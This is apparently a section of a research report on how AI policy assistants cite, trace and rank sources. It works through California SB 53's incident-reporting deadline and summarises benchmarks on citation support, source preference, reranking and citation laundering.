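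Legislatures make the same kind of substitution when they amend a deadline. If California cut the 15 days to 10, a model trained earlier might write "15 days" and cite the amended section. Checking that every number, date and name in a claim appears in the cited passage would catch this error, unless the passage also mentions the old figure. Models may rely on memory less often when the change is small. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the rates for the two models they tested were 4.6 and 8.5 per cent, compared with 16.3 and 17.6 per cent for moves of 120 to 200 years. About a quarter of the largest model's answers also included an objection to the altered source, which is helpful when the source is wrong but less so when the law has changed.

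Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage can't confirm a claim if the model didn't use it. This seems too strong for claims about what a statute requires. If the current section sets a 15-day deadline, the deadline is 15 days, wherever the model got the number. The origin of the answer matters more when the cited passage is commentary. If the model learned a claim from news stories similar to the one it cites, a reader may mistake the model's memory and the cited story for separate pieces of evidence.

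### Citations in deep research reports

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested citations in longer reports. The team, from PricewaterhouseCoopers, set up 14 models as deep research agents with web search and gave them questions from two public benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages. It then ran three checks:

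- Does the link open?
- Is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
- Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

A model acting as judge answered the second and third questions. For a sentence about the 15-day deadline, the Cal OES page would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
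| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
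| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore miss most of the failures. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. None of the 14 models tested is a current flagship.

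The team then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, for two of the models. The share of supported sentences fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues summarise the fall in support as about 42 per cent on average, but this is the average of two percentage-point drops, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. That is plausible, but longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support.

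The scores have other weaknesses. Onweller and colleagues call the third check "factual accuracy", but a sentence failed if the judge found its facts contradicted, absent from the page or uncertain. A true sentence with the wrong citation therefore failed too, and the results don't show how many sentences were false. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that ended a paragraph of its own analysis with one citation would have lost marks for every sentence the source didn't cover.

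For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. In a long statute, that might include little beyond the title and opening summary. These may be enough to judge the topic, but anyone adapting the test for legal sources should give the judge the cited section. The judge may also make mistakes or favour reports written by a similar model. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, although GPT-5.4 alone accounted for 2,159 of the links tested.

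The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Every figure in the "produced a cited report" column is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model better than 130. If so, Pixtral Large's score comes from only five reports, and small differences between models mean little.

The large gap between relevance and support is probably real despite these problems, though the exact percentages may not be reliable. Limiting an assistant to two tool calls would be a poor response, because it may need more than that to get from a news story to the statute. Letting the assistant search widely but write each claim with only the relevant passages in view would be better, though Onweller and colleagues didn't test this.

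### A provenance record for one deadline

Software can save the details of a source as the assistant reads it, or try to reconstruct them from the finished answer. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Large Language Model Sourcing* between tracing methods that developers build into a system and methods that infer a source later. Built-in methods give explicit evidence but require changes to the system, while inference gives only probabilities. For a policy assistant, saving the details during reading takes little effort, and they belong in the provenance record.

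The table shows two records for the SB 53 deadline. The assistant read the statute for the first record and only the CalMatters article for the second.

| Field | Record from the statute | Record from the news story |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it | AI companies have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to California |
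| Passage | "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" | "must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days" |
| Address | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13(c)(1), in a copy of the enacted bill on the law firm Sidley's website | Article on the CalMatters website |
| Issuer | California Legislature | CalMatters |
| Source class | Official text | Commentary only |
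| Date and version | Chapter 138, 29 September 2025 | December 2025, no version of the law identified |
| Opened or search excerpt | Opened | Article opened, statute not opened |
| Origin | The statute itself | SB 53, named in the article |

The same CalMatters article would count as independent reporting on what Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani thinks of the law, because the reporter quotes him directly.

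Both records contain the right number of days, but the news story doesn't say when the 15 days begin. It also reports that the law "only targets" companies with $500 million in annual revenue, but the statute's reporting duty applies to any frontier developer. The revenue threshold defines a "large frontier developer", which has extra duties such as publishing a safety framework. CalMatters was partly right, because the $1 million penalty for failing to report covers only large developers, but a smaller company that relied on the article could conclude that it had no duty to report.

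The article also implies that urgent reports go to the state. Under the statute, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, which could be a local police force, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline needs its own record, since a single record for both deadlines would not show which passage supports each one.

Official explanations can also be wrong. A California Assembly committee analysis correctly applies the duty to any frontier developer, but puts the deadline at 15 days "of the incident". The statute counts the 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. If an incident happened on 1 March and the developer discovered it on 20 March, the deadline would be 16 March according to the analysis, before the developer knew about the incident, but 4 April under the statute.

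Some secondary sources quote the law directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the deadline in a footnote to its guide to frontier AI regulations. The quotation omits the opening words "Subject to paragraph (2)" without marking the omission, although it later includes the 24-hour rule. If an assistant has read only the footnote, its record should name METR as the source of the quotation and show that the assistant has not opened the statute. The class stays "commentary only" until the assistant compares the quotation with the official text.

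The address and issuer fields can also point to different organisations. The Legislature wrote SB 53, but the copy in the first record is on a law firm's website. *CA SB53* (2025), a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, lists the official address of the text, so an assistant could open that version and replace the address in the record. Counsel Stack's copy of section 22757.13 has the same wording for the deadline, which makes a copying error less likely.

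The version field matters when the law changes. In November 2026 a state report recommended that California expand its safety incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This is a recommendation, so the 15-day deadline still stands. If the Legislature later amends the section, software could find every saved claim that relies on Chapter 138 and send it for checking. It couldn't do that with the second record, which names the law but not its version.

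Software should fill in as many of these fields as it can. It can record which pages the assistant opened, when it opened them and which characters it copied, whereas a model asked for these details later may give a plausible but wrong answer. The software should mark a source "opened" only if the cited section loaded, because a search excerpt can stop after "within 15 days" and a long page can load only in part. The model has to write the claim and propose the source class, and both need checking against the passage. The complete record should stay with the claim when one model passes its notes to another.

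## Finding and preferring the official text

An assistant can record a claim as based on official text only after it has found and opened that text. It often starts from a news story or a law firm's note and has to work back to the original document.

### From an article to the law

Suppose an assistant has read the CalMatters article on California's 15-day reporting deadline and now needs the statute. It first has to identify the exact law. The bill number in the article, SB 53, is ambiguous because California restarts its bill numbers every two years, and the previous SB 53 was about storing firearms. A session year, chapter number or code section removes the ambiguity.

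A model that lacks the right identifier may invent one. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research tool that required a DOI, the standard identifier for academic papers, for every document. When the model didn't have the correct DOI, it produced a plausible one that belonged to a different paper. The tool then quoted that paper accurately, so its checks didn't detect the error. Comparing the title and date of the opened document with the article's description would catch most of these mistakes.

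The assistant then looks for the law on an official site, such as the legislature's site for a statute, the Federal Register for a new federal regulation or the court's site for a judgment. Searching these sites by a law's nickname works badly because official titles often leave it out, as with the regulation that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Official sites also have summaries, such as the Cal OES page on incident reports, and an assistant can mistake one for the rule. Numbered sections and a formal citation such as "Chapter 138" are better signs that a page contains the law itself than a .gov address, which identifies only the publisher.

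The research agent in *VeriTrace* (2026) does not access content behind paywalls or logins, which is a sensible limit. This matters little for statutes, which governments usually publish free, but more for federal court filings and for technical standards that a regulation adopts by reference. Paywalls seem to be rare among the pages that ordinary AI search cites. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) downloaded the sources of the AI-written answers that appear above Google's search results and found paywalls on only 262 pages, under 1 per cent. They could usually save only the headline and opening paragraphs of those pages. An assistant that can read only part of a page should record it as partly opened.

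A scanned file is a picture of a page, so software has to recognise the characters before a model can search them. If the software misreads "15 days" as "16 days", comparing the assistant's quotation with the stored text won't reveal the error, because both contain it. *DUET* (2026) includes instructions for agents that work with company filings to look for another form of the same document, such as a web page, when a PDF won't load, and never to cite the version they couldn't open. The same instructions would suit legal research.

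The assistant also has to open the current version. A legislature's site may keep the introduced, amended and enacted texts of a bill, and a search can lead to any of them. Pages also change after an assistant has read them. Xu and colleagues could confirm only 48 per cent of the claims in Google's answers about climate, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them. Statutes change far less often than forecasts, but an assistant should still save a dated copy of each page it reads.

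Even the current code can contain rules that no longer apply. Michigan's unemployment law still includes a formula that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. In the study by Afane and colleagues, the research tool STARA quoted that date but still reported the formula as Michigan's method. The question hadn't specified whether expired rules counted, so the assistant's search instructions should specify whether to include them.

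If any of this fails, the claim remains commentary-only, and the record should show where the search stopped. Opening the section and finding no deadline is evidence that the deadline may be somewhere else or may not exist, but a PDF failing to load is not evidence about the law. The tool in *MuninAI* must either cite the exact sentence that supports its answer or return "not_found". A policy assistant needs that rule plus a separate result for documents it could not open.

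### What models prefer without training

An assistant may find that an official page and an article disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested language models to see which sources they favour when nobody has taught them to choose. The 13 models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

Each test item gave a model two tables about an invented person, building, event or other subject. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the right one. The researchers asked first without naming any sources, then with each table attributed to a source. They also invented the sources, which included local newspapers, civil registries, social media users and ordinary people, so that opinions about real outlets wouldn't affect the result. They showed each of the 7,440 pairs of tables in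 both orders because models tend to favour one position over the other.

The measure of preference is the change in the probability of an answer once the sources have names:

Source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources)

Suppose attributing answer A to a registry and answer B to a newspaper raises the probability of A from 50 to 60 per cent. The preference for the registry over the newspaper is then 10 percentage points.

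All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked a value, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

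| Social media claim | Average shift in preference | Favoured source |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models reacted far more strongly to one person's repeated text than to two people who agreed, although the agreement is better evidence. An assistant faces a similar problem when it reads one official page and several articles that contain the same mistake. Research agents seem to have this weakness too. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), agents tested on the DeepHalluBench benchmark favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. An assistant should therefore trace copies of a report to their origin and count them as one source.

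Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

They had more success with fine-tuning, or further training, on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to give the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. The training minimised this loss:

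L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences. The second has four times the weight and penalises the student for changing its answer because of repetition. A final 200 training steps used only the first term.

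The training examples came from 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and individuals. The researchers then tested the student on new subjects and on government and social media sources, which it hadn't seen in training. The test prompt told it to consider credibility. When a government table was compared with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a cut of 79.2 per cent. The student kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference for government. Against social media, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

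The method probably needs more work before it would help a policy assistant. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this test. Real articles, however, repeat a mistake in different words. The models also answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning step by step. The study compared kinds of publisher, so it can't show whether a model would prefer a regulation to a press release from the same agency.

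The names of real sources also strongly influence models' choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open models. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably shifted the choices. Models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when they appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist ones.

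Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preference, and sometimes strengthened it. Specific instructions worked better in a shopping task, where GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when told to focus on price. An instruction such as "for what a law requires, cite the enacted text" may therefore be more useful than "be objective", though Khan and colleagues didn't test it.

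Preferences also depended on how a source's name appeared. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons under its full name but only 53 per cent under its handle on X. A model might likewise pass over a genuine official document at an unfamiliar address, or choose a convincing imitation. Software should check the address against a list of official sites so that the model doesn't have to guess.

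### Which sources AI search cites

Commercial systems combine a model's preferences with a search engine's ranking. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 web pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions about shopping, facts, debates and other everyday topics. It scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including relevance to the question and the authority of the website. The overall score gives extra weight to relevance, accuracy and neutrality.

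| System | Relevance | Website authority | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.63 | 3.99 | 79.4 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 cited the most authoritative sites but came sixth for relevance. Gensee, a search tool, was stronger on relevance than on authority. A policy assistant needs both, since an authoritative page on the wrong subject can't support a claim. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Gensee, so its third place warrants some caution. A language model did the grading after being calibrated on 45 pages that people had scored. Its average error for freshness was 0.91 points, so the benchmark is a weak guide to whether a system finds up-to-date law.

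The study of Google AI Overviews covers far more searches. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. They scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites, and compared these websites with the ordinary results for the same queries.

| Ordinary results compared | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
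|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI Overviews used sources that were more credible than the first page of search results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top results, which people are most likely to read. Almost 30 per cent of the cited websites didn't appear on the first page. None of the five most cited websites (YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today) publishes law.

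For queries about law and government, social media and similar platforms made up 15 per cent of the AI Overviews' citations, compared with 38 per cent of the links on the first page. The credibility scores covered only half of the 2,708 citations in this category and don't distinguish a statute from an article about it. Neither study measured how often AI search cites the official text when one exists, which is the figure a builder would most want.

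Credible websites didn't guarantee accurate citations either. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of them, which had little to do with the quality of the source. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because the researchers couldn't read the social media pages. Even if those pages supported every claim that cited them, about 5 per cent would still be unsupported.

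### Reranking by source reliability

A builder can change which pages reach the model by reordering the search results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document and λ(s) is the reliability score for source type s. The researchers chose the scores themselves, giving government 0.90, established news 0.75 and blogs 0.50.

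The table applies these scores to the question of how long a developer has to report an incident under SB 53. The similarity values are invented for illustration.

| Document | Gives the deadline? | Similarity | Source score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's blog post | Yes | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| CalMatters article | Yes | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| SB 53, reporting section | Yes | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
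| Cal OES page | No | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the blog post first and the statute third. Reranking moves the statute to the top, so an assistant that reads only the first result gets the official text.

If the statute is missing from the collection, the Cal OES page moves from last place to first, ahead of an article that answers the question. The assistant may then report that it found no deadline, or supply one from memory. With these scores, a government page outranks a news story whenever its similarity is more than 83 per cent of the story's (0.75 ÷ 0.90), and outranks a blog post whenever its similarity is more than 56 per cent of the post's.

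Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents and ten questions. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48 to 72 per cent. They defined relevance by topic, not source, so the gain probably arose because relevant documents in this collection tended to come from high-scoring sources. They had also planted ten misleading documents from low-scoring sources. The average number of these in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and for two questions the number rose from one to two. Misleading documents with false source labels were even harder to suppress.

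In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) estimated the scores instead of setting them in advance. Their system runs a set of test questions against every source and picks the winning answer to each question by vote. It then scores each source by how often its answers matched the winning ones, and repeats the vote with those scores as weights. When a user asks a question, the system starts with the most reliable source and skips any that has no relevant answer. This procedure would pass over the Cal OES page.

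The voting is less suitable for law. If three websites date the end of the Diffusion Rule to May 2025 and the Federal Register dates it to November 2026, the websites win the first vote and the Register's score falls, even though its date is correct. A policy assistant could use the skipping rule without the vote. It would first discard passages that don't answer the question, then put the official text first among the rest.

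### Surveying statutes directly

Reranking can only promote documents that the search has already found. STARA, a tool from Stanford University, instead works through a whole legal code. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how it does this:

1. Software splits the code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words.
2. It adds the headings, definitions and opening words that each passage depends on.
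3. A broad keyword filter selects several thousand passages that might be relevant.
4. A language model reads each one and decides whether it matches the researcher's question.

The second step matters because a clause can be meaningless on its own. One clause in the US Code concerns savings from transferring agencies to "the Corporation". STARA adds the definition, which identifies this as the US International Development Finance Corporation. It also adds the opening words, which show that the clause lists part of a plan the President must send to Congress.

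Surani and colleagues compared STARA's results with lists that people had compiled:

| Survey | Already listed | Newly found | Correct in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% |
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% |

STARA also found at least 99.5 per cent of the items already on each list. The samples suggest that some new finds are mistakes. If 4 per cent of the 6,814 reporting sections are wrong, that is about 270 errors. But most of the new finds are probably real, and an assistant that relied on the older lists would have missed them.

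General research agents did badly at this task. In the best of three runs for each product on the criminal provisions, Gemini Deep Research found 14.4 per cent of the known items and OpenAI's equivalent found 4.4 per cent. Those products are now well out of date, but they were designed to summarise a selection of pages, which is a poor way to answer "list every law that...".

Access to the official text did not guarantee a correct reading. When the model was given the raw text with only basic instructions, 58 per cent of the provisions it reported as crimes actually were crimes, compared with 98 per cent for the full system. The full system described both the offence and the penalty correctly in only 76 per cent of a sample, up from 28 per cent with raw text.

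Official compilers miss provisions partly because states use different terms for the same idea or put the relevant words in a definition or cross-reference, according to Afane and colleagues' study of state unemployment law. For Michigan, the US Department of Labor's compilation lacked nine provisions across the 31 questions tested. STARA has a similar weakness, because its keyword filter sometimes excluded provisions with unusual wording.

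This approach also depends on structured files. RegLab, the Stanford group behind STARA, lists the US Code, the Code of Federal Regulations, San Francisco's municipal code and the statutes of all 50 states as supported in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Adding another code requires structured text such as XML or HTML, which rules out many scanned local ordinances. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) notes that comprehensive, structured collections of state law are not easily available to researchers, and introduces one covering the statutes of all 50 states.

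### Can official sources be wrong?

Preferring official sources may look like deferring to institutions that make mistakes or serve their own interests. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

The objection is strong for factual claims but much weaker for statements of what a rule requires. If lobbyists wrote a bad deadline into a statute, the statute is still the best source for the deadline. But when an agency estimates that its rule will cost firms very little, it has an interest in the answer, and independent research may be better evidence. A single reliability score of 0.90 for government applies equally to both claims. The preference should depend on the claim as well as the publisher.

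Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports to Congress that the law requires agencies to make public through GovInfo, the government's document site, but found only 42 there. They searched elsewhere online for a sample of 55 missing reports and found 12. As with the unenforced Diffusion Rule, the official text alone is a poor guide to what happens in practice.

The distinction is harder to apply when a rule's wording is unclear. An event may count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 on one reading of the definition but not on another. Cal OES's reading wouldn't settle the question, just as an agency's FAQ wouldn't. The assistant should therefore quote the definition, attribute the reading to Cal OES and look for arguments for a different one.

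## Tracing repeated reports to their origin

Some policy facts have no published official text. A bill may exist only as a leaked draft, or officials may have described a rule to a few companies before publishing it. An assistant researching such a fact often finds several articles that agree, and it must judge how strongly their agreement supports the claim. That depends on whether the articles share an origin, the earliest source from which a set of reports takes a claim. Sources are independent if each learned the fact without relying on the others or on a shared origin. Five articles based on one press leak are not independent, so together they provide about as much evidence as one.

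Journalists and intelligence analysts use the term "circular reporting" when a claim from one source appears to come from several. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues gave two examples of false stories that spread from site to site: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy a second time.

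### What agreement is worth

Suppose an article reports that an unpublished draft rule sets a 10-day deadline. Before reading the article, the assistant thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a reporter would publish the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and under Bayes' rule each independent report multiplies the odds by 3.

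| Reports found | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One article | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent articles | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Five independent articles | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Five articles that copy one leak | 3 to 1 | 75% |

An assistant that mistook the copies for independent reports would be 99.6 per cent confident in claims that are true only 75 per cent of the time.

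Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, showed why the copies drop out. If H is the claim, X is the first report of it and Y is the second, the likelihood ratio for both reports together is:

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

The second bracket compares how likely Y is to repeat X's report when the claim is true and when it is false. A website that republishes everything has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of a website that republishes 40 per cent of reports, if it is equally likely to republish true and false ones.

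A repeated report adds evidence if the second reporter did something that could have exposed a mistake. Suppose a newspaper phones the agency before publishing, and then publishes 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. The second bracket is 1.5, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has used cases like this to argue that dependent opinions can carry weight. As Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence*, her point is that people who copy an answer may have double-checked it, or at least confirmed that its author is reliable. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also argues that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general. These objections give an assistant a reason to look for signs of checking, but they don't apply to an article that only credits another article.

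Barnett counts two opinions as one if learning the first lets you predict the second with certainty, even if neither source copied the other. Akin Gump and Cassidy Levy Kent, for example, may both have taken the word "rescinded" from the Commerce Department's press release on the AI Diffusion Rule. If so, their agreement is no evidence that Commerce used the word correctly, even if neither firm saw the other's note.

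The number of reports matters much less once the assistant has the official text open. The repealing regulation is enough to show that BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and fifty articles about it would add almost no evidence.

### Repetition persuades people and models

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The two groups' confidence that the economy would improve differed by only 2 points on a 100-point scale. Both groups were at least 13 points more confident than a third group, which read one article on each side. Most readers could pick out the experts afterwards, so forgetting doesn't explain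 the result. However, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, a study using mock social media posts, found that independent agreement carried more weight than repetition as the number of posts grew.

Language models have a similar weakness. Schuster and colleagues found it with exact duplicates, and Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found it with paraphrases. Naphade showed four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to contested yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70 to 77 per cent of the answers, while distinct documents changed 63 to 68 per cent. When an answer changed, it took slightly more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5).

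### LaunderBench

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect when pages that cite one another all lead back to one weak source. Treating such pages as independent confirmation is citation laundering. Overstatement, or claiming more than a passage supports, is a different error that can happen with a single source.

The benchmark has 100 scenarios about invented people, places and things, so a model can't know the answers from training. Each scenario has five web pages and shows which page cites which. In one, the question is the melting point of "Karneth bronze". Four reference pages give 924 °C as an established figure, and all four cite a hobbyist's blog. The hobbyist never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the number a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established and "widely documented across multiple sources". In other scenarios,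 the original source is an anonymous forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit, a content-farm article or a piece of satire.

A model could avoid laundering by doubting everything, so 96 of the scenarios have a matched control. Each control contains the same claim, but at least two independent primary records support it, such as a laboratory report and a certified registry entry. The table shows how often each of the twelve models presented the claim as established.

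| Model | Weak origin (lower is better) | Independent records (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
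| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

Seven models laundered 29 to 96 per cent of the weak claims. Five laundered 0 to 5 per cent and still accepted most of the controls. Sonnet accepted only 79 per cent of the controls, partly because it sometimes objected to the placeholder web addresses used in the test. With a plainer prompt, it accepted 94 of the 96.

In 79 per cent of the laundered answers from the six worst models, the stated reasons included the number of sources that agreed. Laundering also depended on how the pages cited one another. GPT-4.1 laundered 33 of 34 scenarios in which each page cited the one before it, but only 7 of 33 in which every page cited the origin directly. When an editor's note on one page warned that the figure came from a single unsupported source, no model laundered more than 4 per cent of the claims.

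Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. Five people checked a sample of 72 answers, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on every one. The exact rates are less dependable than the ranking. On the original scenarios, written by Claude Opus, the five commercial models that laundered most had an average rate of 67 per cent. Their average fell to 31 per cent on a new set written by o3 and 39 per cent on one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five careful models laundered nothing in either new set.

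All the scenarios are synthetic and in English, so the results can't show how common laundering is in real research. Jiao and colleagues ran the tests in June and July 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and didn't test Gemini 4.

### When only the links changed

A model can pass the main test without following any links. In many scenarios the original author admits to guessing, and a model that reacts to this will be cautious even if it ignores who cites whom. To distinguish this reaction from tracing citations, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The sets in each pair had the same claim, pages and number of citations, and differed only in where two citations pointed. In one set every page led back to a single registry entry, and in the other the pages led back to two separate entries.

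| Model | Called established, one origin | Called established, two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 66 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 |

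Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively. Haiku and Sonnet had looked just as careful in the main test, but they were mostly reacting to the origin's wording. When that wording was neutral, they accepted most claims that had only one origin. Four other models accepted nearly everything in both versions.

A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers added a sentence to the original pages saying the claim was the author's personal guess, no model called more than 4 of 100 claims established, whether there was one origin or two. The ability to read links doesn't explain the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the single origin in 84 cases when asked, yet it called the claim established in 98. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, did respond to the links, going from 18 to 99.

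A single official record is good evidence for many facts, so calling a claim established from one registry entry isn't always a mistake. The test is therefore better at showing whether a model uses the links than how often it is wrong. Jiao and colleagues also note that a model that accepts everything may be applying a low standard of proof, so the result doesn't show that it never looks at the links.

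### Passing the judgement to the next model

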